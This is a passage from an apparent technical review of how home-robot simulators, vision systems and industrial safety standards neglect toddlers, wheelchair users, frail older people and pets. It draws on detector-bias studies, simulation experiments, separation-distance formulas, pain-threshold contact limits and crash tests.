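In 2018, animation researchers used about half an hour of dog motion capture to generate animations of a dog walking, trotting, jumping and lying down. In 2020, a robotics team used recordings of a dog to teach a four-legged robot to move like one. Like the infants' walking paths, these recordings helped robots move but didn't teach them to avoid dogs.

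None of the nine simulators in the earlier table is described as having a moving pet. VirtualHome's demonstration code places a cat on a sofa, but only as an object in the scene. Game developers sell many animated dogs, and a developer could import one into many of these simulators. The simulators would still lack rules for when the dog sleeps, follows someone to the kitchen, or attacks the robot.

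### Why random jitter is not enough

The simplest way to make an avatar less predictable is to add random jitter to an adult's path. Suppose the simulator adds a new random error to the avatar's speed ten times a second, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. The errors mostly cancel out, so after two seconds the avatar is typically only about 13 cm ahead of or behind where it would have been without them.

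If a toddler walking at 0.6 metres per second stops just after the robot has predicted her path, two seconds later she will be 1.2 metres from where the robot expected her to be. Jitter would have to be nine times as strong to routinely produce errors that large. The avatar would then lurch back and forth at nearly 3 metres per second, which no toddler does.

Adding jitter to an adult's path imitates a dog just as badly, because it produces neither long periods of stillness nor sudden sprints. A dog can sleep for an hour without moving, then run to the front door when the bell rings. A robot trained on jittered paths would probably learn to leave a little more room around everyone, which helps with small errors but not with a dog that gets up as the robot steps over it.

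Random errors also don't depend on the robot. They move the avatar away from it as often as toward it, and the avatar still heads for its original destination. But a toddler who sees her stuffed rabbit in the robot's laundry basket heads for the robot, and if it moves aside to let her pass, she turns and follows it.

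## How a missing group changes what a robot sees and learns

If a robot has never practised with toddlers or wheelchair users, its vision system may not recognise them, or its policy may do the wrong thing even when they are recognised. The evidence for the first problem is stronger, because researchers have counted missed and misplaced detections in real photographs. Most of the evidence for the second comes from simulated people who differ in their strategy or how rushed they are, not in age or disability.

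### Retraining a vision system on wheelchair users

Robots commonly use two kinds of software to track people. A person detector draws a box around each person in an image. A pose estimator marks joints such as elbows and knees, which help a robot work out which way someone is facing or reaching. For *WheelPose*, Huang and colleagues tested Detectron2, a widely used program that does both, on 2,464 images of wheelchair users. They took the images from 84 YouTube videos because no existing collection focused on wheelchair users.

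The team then trained the program further on synthetic images. In the best version, a program generated movements from written descriptions. The team fixed each figure's legs to a wheelchair, added small random leg movements and put the figures in front of pictures of home interiors. An ordinary desktop computer produced 70,000 images in about 12 hours.

| Extra training images | Detection, main score | Detection, loose match | Detection, strict match | Joints, main score |
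|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 71.5 | 28.5 | 63.1 |
| Synthetic people without wheelchairs | 31.0 | 63.6 | 25.1 | 53.3 |
| Synthetic wheelchair users | 69.5 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 67.9 |

A detection counts only if the program's box overlaps the correct one closely enough. The main score, out of 100, averages results over ten overlap standards, from loose to strict. The program often found a wheelchair user but drew a box that cut off part of the body, so its starting score of 35 doesn't mean that it missed two thirds of the people. In a hallway, if the box ends at the knees, the robot may treat the space occupied by the footrests as free.

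Synthetic images without wheelchairs made the program worse, so synthetic images alone don't explain the improvement. In another version, Huang and colleagues kept the stock figures and backgrounds from those images, changing only the movements and adding wheelchairs. Detection still rose to 68.7. Nearly all of the gain in detection came from showing the program people in wheelchairs, and more varied bodies and backgrounds added little. Generated movements worked about as well as motion capture, which is encouraging for groups whose movements researchers have seldom recorded.

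Thirteen wheelchair users rated the movements before the final training. They watched a skeleton perform each one and scored, from 1 to 7, how easily they could do it and how often they did. The generated movements averaged 5.0 for ease and 4.5 for frequency. Two participants with injuries high on the spine found many more of the movements difficult than the others did. Dropping the lowest-rated tenth of the movements improved both scores by less than half a point compared with dropping a random tenth, which is only weak support for Huang and colleagues' view that such ratings are vital.

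All the raters had spinal injuries, so they couldn't say much about how people with cerebral palsy or muscular dystrophy move. The more varied set of bodies also left out children under about ten.

Retraining introduced some new mistakes. The program found ankles far more often than before but hips about 19 percent less often, because the wheelchair hides them. It drew legs on people who had none. It also detected people in empty wheelchairs. In a home where an empty wheelchair stands beside the bed every night, a robot might wait for someone who isn't there to move.

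WheelPose's software can add walkers, canes and crutches, but the team tested only wheelchairs. A cane may be harder to recognise than a wheelchair. *X-World* (2021), which presents a street simulator with disabled pedestrians, asks how a vision system could reliably recognise something so long and narrow. Improvements with wheelchairs therefore may not carry over to canes.

### Children whom detectors miss

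Researchers have mainly used street scenes to measure how often software fails to detect children, with self-driving cars in mind. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, took the published results of 33 detection methods on one set of urban photographs and labelled each person as a child or an adult. The 24 most accurate methods all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. But the photographs contained only about 40 children, and Brandão did the labelling alone.

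In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 591 children and 19,524 adults in four sets of street images. On average, the eight detectors they tested missed 44 percent of the children and 24 percent of the adults. In night images, they missed 63 percent of the children and 38 percent of the adults, though only about 70 children appeared in those images.

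The most accurate detectors had the largest relative gap. Faster R-CNN missed 5 percent of adults and 26 percent of children, five times the rate. PRNet, the least accurate, missed 45 percent of adults and 61 percent of children. A developer who picks the detector with the best overall score will also protect children better, but much less than they would expect from that score. Home robots in 2026 probably use newer detectors that miss fewer people of every age, but this may not close the gap, since better detectors in this comparison helped adults most.

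Li and colleagues suspect that size is the main cause, because children take up fewer pixels and detectors struggle with small figures. Brandão adds that children are scarce in the training photographs, partly because they are in school when people take the pictures, and that they run, sit and bend down more than adults do. If small size were the whole problem, it would mostly disappear in a home, where a two-year-old 2 metres from a robot looks about five times as tall in the image as an adult 20 metres from a car.

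Scarcity and posture would still matter in a home, where a robot also sees people from unusual angles. When a toddler stands one metre from a humanoid whose camera is 1.6 metres up, the camera looks down at the top of her head at about 36 degrees, a view that a car's camera rarely has of a pedestrian.

Furniture also hides people from the feet up. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including three recent general-purpose ones, on street images with labelled poses, and found that hiding the joints of the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the upper body or the head. They didn't compare ages, but a coffee table can hide the lower half of a toddler while leaving most of an adult in view, and a walker partly covers its user's legs.

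These miss rates apply to single images, and a robot's camera takes many images a second. Misses in successive images aren't independent. A child sitting behind a laundry basket looks much the same from one image to the next, so a detector that misses her once will probably miss her again until she or the robot moves. If the misses were independent, Faster R-CNN would miss the same child in five images in a row only about once in 800 times.

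### Training for the average

Suppose the vision system works and the robot can tell a toddler from an adult. Whether it treats them differently depends on its policy, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average reward over the simulated population:

average reward = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + *w*₃*R*₃ + …

Here *w* is a group's share of the robot's encounters, and *R* is the average reward the robot earns with that group. If toddlers' share is zero, their term disappears. Two policies that behave identically around adults then get the same score, even if one stops for toddlers and the other runs into them.

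A robot trained in simulated homes without toddlers won't necessarily do badly with them. If it learned to keep a metre away from every adult, it may keep a metre away from toddlers too. But this would be a by-product of what it learned from adults, and nothing in its training would have corrected it if it went closer to toddlers instead.

A group that appears rarely in training can affect what a robot learns almost as little as a group that is missing. Suppose the robot loses 100 points for each collision and 1 point for each second of delay. Slowing down near everybody adds a second to each encounter and cuts the chance of colliding with a toddler from 10 percent to 2 percent, while the chance of colliding with an adult stays the same. If toddlers make up 5 percent of encounters, slowing down saves an average of 0.05 × 0.08 × 100 = 0.4 points per encounter but loses 1 point to the delay,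 so training will push the robot away from slowing down. Toddlers would have to make up more than 12.5 percent of encounters for slowing down to improve the robot's score.

If the robot can recognise toddlers, it can slow down only for them. The average penalty for slowing down drops to 0.05 points and the saving stays at 0.4, so careful behaviour now raises the score. Good perception therefore helps during training as well as in real homes, because the robot loses fewer points by being careful. It does not help training if the simulated homes have no toddlers, since the penalty and the saving are then both zero.

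Averages hide the same problem in testing. Suppose a finished robot collides in 1 percent of its encounters with adults and 10 percent of those with toddlers, and toddlers make up 5 percent of encounters:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

If a robot hits adults in 1 percent of encounters and toddlers in 10 percent, a test with only adults would show a collision rate of 1 percent. Including toddlers in a twentieth of the encounters would raise the rate to 1.45 percent, a difference a developer could easily put down to chance. Yet in 10,000 encounters the robot would hit adults 95 times and toddlers 50 times, so toddlers would account for about a third of the collisions. In a home where a toddler accounts for half of all encounters, the overall rate would be 5.5 percent.

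Reporting each group separately helps only if the test includes enough encounters with each. A test with 100 encounters would include five with toddlers, and this robot would have a 59 percent chance of avoiding a collision in all five. A test with 1,000 encounters would include 50 with toddlers, and five collisions in those 50 would still be consistent with a true collision rate anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent. A developer who wants a useful figure for toddlers has to oversample them.

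### Partners who behave differently

Habitat's developers, Puig and colleagues, tested what happens when a robot trains with one kind of partner and then works with others. The robot and an avatar had to put two objects in their proper places in an unfamiliar house. The developers trained several versions of the robot with different partners, then tested each version first with its training partners and then with a mixed group of ten.

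| Partners in training | Success with those partners | Success with the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| One, which learned alongside the robot | 98.5% | 50.9% |
| One, which always moved the same object | 91.2% | 50.4% |
| Eight, which learned alongside the robot | 92.2% | 48.5% |
| Three, which moved one object, the other, or both | 77.8% | 71.8% |

The fall from 98.5 to 50.9 percent may understate the difficulty with strangers, because each robot had already met about a third of the mixed group. If the first robot did as well as before with that third, it must have succeeded with the others only about 27 percent of the time.

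Practising with eight partners was no better than practising with one, because the eight had ended up behaving in similar ways. Three partners with deliberately different habits helped much more. An avatar library of several hundred people could fail in the same way as the eight partners if the avatars differ in face and clothing but all walk briskly and step aside. However, the robot that practised with three kinds of partner did worse with them than a robot that practised with only one partner did with that partner.

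The partners in this experiment differed in task strategy, meaning which objects they carried, and none of them walked unsteadily or used a mobility aid. The experiment shows that a robot can depend heavily on a narrow range of partners, which makes a similar drop with frail or very young residents plausible, but it doesn't measure how large that drop would be.

Puig and colleagues gave the same task to the 30 volunteers who steered avatars by keyboard. Each volunteer did ten rounds alone, ten with the robot that had trained with one partner, and ten with the robot that had trained with three. Every round succeeded, including those with the one-partner robot, which had failed about half the time with the mixed group of avatars. People were about 34 percent more efficient with the one-partner robot than alone, and about 23 percent more efficient with the three-partner robot, though the difference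 in completion time between the two robots wasn't statistically significant.

The humans did much of the adapting. They worked out the robot's goal and changed their own plans, or moved aside to let it pass. Even so, the robots collided with their avatars in 12 to 13 percent of rounds. These participants could move aside with a keystroke, but a woman with a walker could need ten seconds and run some risk of a fall, and a toddler might not move aside at all. A trial with cooperative, healthy volunteers can therefore make a robot look more adaptable than it is, because the volunteers make up for its mistakes.

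A direct test would be to train the same home robot twice, once with adults only and once with children, frail people, wheelchair users and pets added, and then compare how the two versions perform around all of these groups. WheelPose and Habitat's developers ran similar experiments, the first on vision and the second on strategy.

### The same robots among different pedestrians

In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied testing instead of training. They kept the robots and scenes the same, changed the simulated pedestrians, and checked whether the same robot still performed best.

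The work began with 600 invented people, or personas, from a public collection. Each record included details such as the person's time pressure, patience, attitude to risk, trust in technology and mobility. The language model Gemini 3.7 Flash read each record and answered for that person in eight imagined encounters with a robot, choosing whether to continue, slow down, stop, yield, pass or take a detour. It also rated traits such as how much space the person wanted. A fixed formula turned the answers into seven numbers that control a simulated pedestrian, including a preferred speed of 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second and a reaction delay of 0.15 to 1.2 seconds.

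The pedestrians then met one of three robots:

- The reactive robot looks 2 seconds ahead and changes course only when a collision is close.
- The early-yielding robot looks 4.5 seconds ahead, pulls aside and waits.
- The third robot uses reciprocal avoidance.

The scenes included pavements, crossings, bottlenecks and blocked paths. With 312 scenes, eight populations and three robots, there were 7,488 runs. Tan and colleagues also ran each scene and population without a robot. The difference in a pedestrian's travel time shows how much the robot delayed them:

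delay = time with the robot − time without it

The cleanest comparison uses the same 202 personas twice, first with little or no hurry and then with a deadline. The team changed only the field for hurry in each record and asked the language model again. This reversed the order of two robots in 8.6 percent of comparisons based on the robots' own travel times, 22.4 percent of those based on average pedestrian delay, and 23.9 percent of those based on delay for the most delayed tenth of pedestrians.

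In a reversal, for instance, the reactive robot delays relaxed people more than the early-yielding robot does but delays hurried people less. The averages shifted in that direction. The early-yielding robot delayed hurried people more than relaxed people, while the other two robots delayed them less. A developer who ranked the robots by how fast they finished their errands would usually get the same ranking for both populations, and would miss many of the changes in pedestrian delay.

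The gap between the two kinds of ranking persisted in several checks. With a different language model, deadlines reversed 9.1 percent of rankings by robot travel time and 25.6 percent of those by average pedestrian delay. On a smaller set of scenes, the figures were 3.2 and 10.5 percent with the first model of pedestrian movement, and 2.4 and 35.2 percent with a second. This is good evidence that pedestrian delay is more sensitive to deadlines than robot travel time is, but the size of the effect depends on how the simulator moves people.

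Across all eight populations, the results were:

| Outcome | Reactive | Early yielding | Reciprocal avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Robot hit a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Robot hit something else | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Robot ran out of time | 7.0% | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| Average delay to pedestrians | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Average delay to the most delayed tenth | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

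The robot that gave way earliest hit pedestrians most often, possibly because the pedestrians also step aside, sometimes into the spot where the robot has gone to wait. Reciprocal avoidance caused the least delay, but these pedestrians also follow a reciprocal rule, so they cooperate as that robot's method assumes.

PopNavShift has a group for people with mobility needs, but it contains only 45 personas and represents those needs mainly by capping their speed. Tan and colleagues chart the group's delays but don't give the numbers in the text. They sensibly suggest that robots should make such people slow down or detour less often. The 22.4 percent figure is about deadlines, so it would be misleading to quote it as a finding about disability.

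The simulated pedestrians are moving discs, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, and have no wheelchairs or walkers. The movement model lets a disc slide in any direction, so even a persona who uses a wheelchair can sidestep. The personas' ages had no effect, because the team left demographic details out of the prompts and the formula. Nobody has calibrated the traits against real people, so the language model may misrepresent how a cautious person behaves.

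The scenes are also roomier than a home. The narrowest is 1.8 metres wide, about twice the width of an ordinary hallway. Changing the population altered pedestrian delay by 2.23 seconds in the narrowest scenes and 0.50 seconds in the widest (4.2 metres). That trend may not hold in a hallway, because part of it comes from runs in which a robot got stuck or crashed. When Tan and colleagues counted only scenes that all three robots completed, the effect no longer shrank steadily as the scenes got wider.

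### Avoiding people without recognising them

Many roboticists would reply that a robot can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. A depth camera or laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface, and the robot stops or steers away whether that surface is a toddler, a wheelchair or a sofa. A group's absence from the simulated homes then matters much less, because the robot never had to learn about that group.

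A robot can usually detect an object without recognizing it. A depth sensor doesn't depend on photographs of adults, so it can still register a wheelchair as a large solid object when a person detector misclassifies it. A robot that uses both can treat an object as an obstacle even if the detector fails to identify it. Thin or low objects are harder to detect. A laser that scans one horizontal plane 20 cm above the floor will pass over a dog's tail, and a cane may show up as only a point or two.

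A robot can detect where someone is without being able to predict where they will move next. In July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot, about five feet tall and weighing some 300 pounds, collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. His parents said it knocked him down and ran over his foot, though he wasn't seriously hurt. Knightscope said the boy ran toward the robot, it veered left to avoid him, and he then ran backwards into its front.

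According to the company, the robot detected the boy and steered around him, but they collided because he changed direction, as toddlers often do. According to the parents, the robot also failed to stop when it touched him. In both accounts, detecting an obstacle was not enough to keep a child safe, though one disputed accident can't show how often such collisions happen.

Simulated robots have the same trouble under easier conditions. The three robots in PopNavShift received perfect information about their surroundings and still hit pedestrians in 2 to 5 percent of runs. In Habitat's following task, even the hand-written program that was always given the avatar's location collided in about half of its episodes. Better sensors can't prevent collisions like these, because the robots already had everyone's location.

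A label such as "wheelchair user" can make a robot's predictions worse if the robot has learned too narrow an idea of what it means. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, cranes his neck to look behind him and doesn't follow a straight path. Well-meaning strangers sometimes grab the chair at intersections, turn it round and push him back onto the sidewalk.

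Treviranus, who directs an inclusive design research centre in Toronto, argues that machines will misunderstand Adam too, because developers remove unusual cases from their data as noise. The averaging described above could produce the same result even if developers removed nothing, because one person who rolls backwards among thousands who roll forwards barely affects the score.

A well-known story describes a test of this idea, but the evidence for the story is thin. DREDF (2022), an American disability rights organisation, describes a researcher who showed a driving model images of a friend who propels herself backwards in a wheelchair. The model didn't recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should go ahead, so it would have hit her. The researcher is presumably Treviranus, although the friend is a woman in this version. 1cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier* (2023),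 an anonymous note on a study website, adds that later models, trained to recognise wheelchair users, would have run her over with "greater confidence" because they predicted that she would move forwards.

DREDF calls this kind of evidence anecdotal, and neither version gives the number of models or trials. Treviranus's 2017 article describes Adam but no test. Still, the error in the second half of the story is easy to work out on paper. If a robot predicts that a wheelchair will roll forwards at 0.6 metres per second and it rolls backwards at that speed, the prediction is off by 2.4 metres after two seconds. Software that measured the chair's movement for half a second instead of relying on the label would do much better.

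Measuring movement works well for predicting Adam's path, because he keeps moving in the same direction. It works less well for a toddler, whose movement over the last half second is a poor guide to the next two seconds, and it doesn't help with a sleeping dog, which hasn't moved. If the robot assumed that every obstacle could set off at 2 metres per second, a toddler's top speed, it would have to allow for each one reaching any point within 4 metres in two seconds, and it could hardly move in a furnished room. It therefore has to tell the dog from the sofa, so that it can allow for sudden movement from the dog but not from the sofa.

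When a robot and a woman with a walker can't both fit in a hallway, one of them has to give way. A depth sensor can measure the lack of space but not how hard it is for her to back up. The simplest answer is for the robot to yield to everyone, which doesn't require it to classify people. But PopNavShift's early-yielding robot, which came closest to that policy, ran out of time in 13 percent of its runs. A robot that reverses to make room for the walker can also back into a toddler who has followed it down the hallway.

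## Safety distances and contact limits

A robot that can't predict where a toddler will go can still avoid hitting her by stopping before she reaches it. Factory engineers calculate the distance this requires with a standard formula that includes the person's approach speed, usually set to an adult's walking speed. Industry also limits how hard a robot may touch someone, and those limits come largely from tests on healthy working-age adults.

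### How much room a robot needs to stop

Suppose a robot and a person are moving straight toward each other. The robot takes a reaction time *T*r to notice the person and start braking, then a stopping time *T*s to come to rest. The person keeps coming at speed *v*h during both. The robot travels at its full speed *v*r while it reacts, then covers a braking distance *B*. The designer adds an allowance *C* for reach and sensor error, because a sensor may miss an outstretched hand or misjudge a position by several centimetres. The separation distance *S* is the total:

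*S* = *v*h(*T*r + *T*s) + *v*r × *T*r + *B* + *C*

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the same sum but splits *C* into three parts: how far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it, the error in the person's position, and the error in the robot's position.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 International Organization for Standardization (ISO) specification for industrial robots that share space with workers. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts the formula in a binding annex, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the old and new industrial standards.

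The usual value of *v*h is 1.6 metres per second. It comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety equipment around machines, according to *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022). Designers use it when the robot doesn't measure the person's speed (*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, 2021). *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) says that robots in industry typically don't.

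For example, a home robot might move at 0.6 metres per second, react in 0.2 seconds, and then brake to a stop in another 0.4 seconds over 0.12 metres. With 0.2 metres added for reach and error, the safety distance for a walking adult would be 0.96 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.2 = 1.40 metres.

The formula also works in reverse, to find the fastest speed at which the robot may move toward someone at a given distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) derives this version, in which *a* is how quickly the robot can slow down (here 1.5 metres per second each second):

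*v*r ≤ √(*v*h² + (*a* × *T*r)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *a* × *T*r − *v*h

| Who is approaching | Speed | Separation distance | Robot's top speed at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult with a walker | 0.5 m/s | 0.74 m | 0.86 m/s |
| Walking adult | 1.6 m/s | 1.40 m | 0.35 m/s |
| Running child | 2.5 m/s | 1.94 m | 0.16 m/s |
| Running dog | 5 m/s | 3.44 m | Must already have stopped |

If the robot assumes 1.6 metres per second for everyone, it starts braking 54 cm too late for the running child. In the worst case, when sensor error uses up the whole allowance, she reaches the robot 0.4 seconds after she comes within range, while it is still moving at 0.3 metres per second. They collide at 2.8 metres per second, of which 2.5 is her own speed. Even when the formula stops the robot before contact, a child can still run into it at that speed, so a hard or sharp-edged robot is a hazard even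 when it is standing still.

### Slower people get less room

The formula gives the woman with the walker about half as much room as the walking adult. At a distance of 1 metre, it would also let the robot approach her more than twice as fast. This makes sense if the only aim is to stop before touching her, because she covers little ground while the robot brakes. But the formula has no term for her inability to step aside or for the risk that she will fall if the robot startles her.

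Her walker makes the gap smaller still. If the robot measures the distance to her trunk and the frame is 40 cm in front of her, a separation distance of 74 cm leaves only 34 cm between the robot and the frame.

A robot that doesn't measure speed would give her more room, because it assumes everyone moves at 1.6 metres per second and starts to stop 1.40 metres away from her. Better tracking removes this accidental protection. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that continuously measure a person's pose and calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach. These methods let a robot keep working about 0.2 metres from someone. That reduces interruptions in a factory, but in a hallway it could mean a robot passes very close to someone who is afraid of falling.

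The simplest fix is to let measured speed increase the safety distance but never reduce it below the adult value. The distance would then be 1.40 metres for the woman and 1.94 metres for the child. A designer could also add a term to account for startling people, but choosing its size would require experiments with frail volunteers.

The formula can run as a separate program that overrides the learned policy, so a robot could keep these distances even if its training never included a child. But training can also teach a robot to get closer than the formula allows. Habitat rewards a robot for following someone at a distance of 1 to 2 metres, and almost all of that range is too close for a child running at 2.5 metres per second.

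### What a large margin costs

A robot that kept 3.44 metres from a dog would need a clear circle of 37 square metres, which is larger than many living rooms. It could hardly work in the same room as the dog, even while the dog slept.

Driving more slowly reduces the distance the robot needs. At 0.2 metres per second, with the same brakes, it would need 1.92 metres for the dog. Even at a very low speed it would need 1.2 metres, because the dog covers a metre during the robot's reaction time.

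Faster reactions help more. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* works through the case of an industrial arm that moves at up to 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100. The arm needs to keep only 0.24 metres from a walking adult, before any allowance for sensor error or reach. By the same calculation, it would need to keep 0.59 metres from the dog.

A humanoid is unlikely to detect a person and stop as quickly as that arm. Its software has to find the person in camera images, often against a cluttered background, and a robot in mid-step may need another step to stop without falling over. If stopping took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.4, the distance for the running child would rise from 1.94 to 3.06 metres.

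Industrial robots reduce the cost of large distances by slowing down before they have to stop. A recent example is *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), in which the robot has an inner boundary *d*₀ and an outer boundary *d*₁. It runs at normal speed when the nearest person is beyond *d*₁, stops when someone is inside *d*₀ and, at a distance *d* in between, multiplies its speed by

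(*d* − *d*₀) / (*d*₁ − *d*₀)

With boundaries at 1.4 and 2.4 metres, a robot 1.9 metres from someone would run at half speed. The system also records where workers spend their time and uses this to propose new boundaries, weighing them against working time and floor space. A home robot could use a similar record to learn that a grandmother naps in a particular chair, but the record would not help with a toddler who visits twice a year.

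A robot that stops in a narrow hallway can block a person using a walker, so it needs a rule for backing up as well as one for stopping.

### How engineers set contact limits

A home robot can't always keep its distance from people, because it may have to hand someone a cup or help them out of a chair. Industrial standards allow contact as long as the force and pressure stay below a contact limit for each part of the body. The limits are higher for a brief impact, where the body part can recoil, than for clamping, where it can't escape.

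Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard keeps the earlier limits for 29 body regions. The limits are in an advisory annex, but the binding text refers to them and requires measurements of force and pressure. The standard excludes consumer products for the home and service robots that deal with the public, so the maker of a home robot may use its limits but doesn't have to.

The clamping limits are based partly on a University of Mainz study. According to DGUV, the German association of accident insurers, the team pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66. They increased the force steadily until each person felt pain, and the force this took varied widely between people. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* confirms that the results went into ISO/TS 15066.

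The specification's limits for impacts and for blunt contact were less well supported because they were estimates from earlier literature. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) set out to replace them in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. They tested 112 adults at 28 places on the body. To test clamping, they pushed a rod into the skin at a millimetre per second until the volunteer pressed a switch to release it. To test impacts, they struck the volunteer with a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg, slightly faster each time, until it hurt or the speed reached 1.25 metres per second. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before a blow.

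Only people of working age (16 to 67 in Germany) could take part in the study, and doctors excluded anyone whose health might cause complications or bias the results. These criteria are reasonable for a study of factory workers, but they exclude toddlers, most frail older people and probably many disabled people.

Behrens and colleagues set each limit at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three quarters of people would already feel slight pain at that force. ISO used the same percentile for its measured pressure limits. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also found that pain began below the ISO limits, though volunteers reached the most pain they could bear only above them. Few of the volunteers who reached that point had even minor bruises. Behrens and colleagues cite evidence that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the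 force at which pain does. Healthy adults therefore have a fair margin between pain and injury, but people with thin skin or brittle bones may have a smaller one.

A contact limit can also depend on the group it is calculated for. Behrens and colleagues calculated their limits for a workforce that is 70 percent male, which gives 79 newtons for blunt clamping on the breastbone. For a group of only women, their statistical model gives about 50 newtons, so a limit meant for a factory would be too high for a home where a woman lives alone.

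The effect of age is less clear. Cámara, Gharbo and Egloff note in *Age and Gender as Factors of Pressure Sensitivity of Pain-Free Persons* that earlier work suggested older people are more sensitive to pressure, but the size of the difference varied widely. Behrens and colleagues read the literature as showing that age matters less than gender or not at all. Researchers can settle this for older people using *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values*, which reports tests on pain-free older adults at the wrist, leg, neck and back, with much the same method.

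The method is harder to extend to the other missing groups because it depends on a volunteer who can tell pain from discomfort and say so at once. A toddler can't do this reliably, a cat can't do it at all, and someone with advanced dementia may not be able to. It would also be hard to justify deliberately hurting any of them to find their limits.

Pain is also a poor guide to whether someone will fall. If a person stood rigidly still, a steady push at height *h* would tip them over once it exceeded

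*F* = *m* × *g* × *b* / *h*

where *m* is their mass, *g* is gravity and *b* is the horizontal distance from their centre of gravity to the edge of their feet. For a 12 kg toddler pushed at a height of 55 cm, with *b* at 6 cm, that is about 13 newtons. For a 60 kg woman pushed at 1.1 metres, with *b* at 8 cm, it is about 43 newtons. Both are well below the 79-newton limit for the breastbone. Most people would take a step and stay up, but a toddler or a frail person often can't. A robot could therefore knock either of them down without exceeding a limit or causing any pain until they reached the floor.

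### Crash tests with child and adult dummies

The best evidence on harder collisions comes from *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022). In tests at a Swiss car-crash laboratory, a wheeled mobility robot struck two dummies with a hard nylon plate. The child dummy was 1.05 metres tall and weighed 15 kg, like a child of three to five. The adult dummy represented an average American man. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

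To measure head injuries, they used the Head Injury Criterion, the same measure that 1X quotes for NEO. With acceleration in multiples of gravity, it is the largest value of

duration × (average acceleration)^2.5

over any period of up to 15 milliseconds. Doubling the average acceleration multiplies the result by nearly six. The team treated 500 as the acceptable maximum for a child.

| Collision | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
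|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head (133 kg robot), injury criterion | 10 | 44 | 549 |
| Child's chest, chance of serious injury | Not significant | Not significant | 32% (60 kg robot), 51% (133 kg) |
| Adult's shin (133 kg robot), chance of fracture | 8% | 15% | 33% |

A score of 549 corresponds to a 14 percent chance of a serious head injury. The highest speed could occur in a home because it combines the movement of the robot and the person. A child running at 2.5 metres per second towards a robot moving at 0.6 metres per second would produce it.

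The child percentages are less certain than the measurements because injury data for children are scarce, so Paez-Granados and Billard scaled the risks from adult data. They had no dummy for an older person, but they estimate that the risk of a fracture is 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70. If the ratio for women held at low speed, an older woman's risk of a broken shin at 1.0 metre per second would be about 15 percent instead of 8 percent.

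Falls were dangerous even after slow collisions. In 7 of 14 trials, the child dummy hit the concrete floor hard enough that a serious head injury was more likely than not. The same was true in one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell. The robot's speed made little difference, because most of the harm came from the drop to the floor. Real falls may do less harm, since carpet is softer than concrete and people can put out their hands, which a dummy can't. Paez-Granados and Billard also acknowledge that the tests can't show how often a real person would fall after being hit. But a bump that scores only 10 on the head injury scale could still put an older woman in hospital if it knocks her over.

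### Do light, soft robots solve the problem?

Makers of home humanoids reply that their robots are much lighter and softer than the machine in these tests. The evidence supports their point about softness better than their point about weight.

When a robot hits a child's head, the severity depends on the combined effect of the two masses:

*m* = (robot's mass × head's mass) / (robot's mass + head's mass)

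The child dummy's head weighed 2.7 kg. With a 133 kg robot, the formula gives 2.65 kg, and with NEO's 30 kg it gives 2.48 kg, a reduction of 6 percent. The reduction is small because almost any robot is much heavier than the head. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, too, mass made little difference to head injuries for robots above 20 kg, though the risk dropped considerably below 10 kg. Figure's 9 percent cut in its robot's mass would hardly matter in such a collision.

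A lighter robot helps more in other collisions. It reduced the risk to the child's chest from 51 to 32 percent. A swinging arm also hits with only part of the robot's weight. If that part is 2 kg, the combined mass falls to 1.15 kg. NEO's light, tendon-driven limbs should therefore make a blow from its hand noticeably less harmful.

Soft covers did much better in the simulations. Replacing a hard surface with rubber lowered the Head Injury Criterion by up to 93 percent. The exact figure is uncertain because the team had checked its model only against crash tests with nylon, but the result fits other findings on playground surfaces. Padding also works when a child runs into a robot that has already stopped, a collision that no separation distance can prevent.

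A falling robot is a harder test of the makers' argument. If a robot of height *L* topples like a stiff pole, the top of it reaches height *h* at a speed of

*v* = √(3*g*(*L* − *h*))

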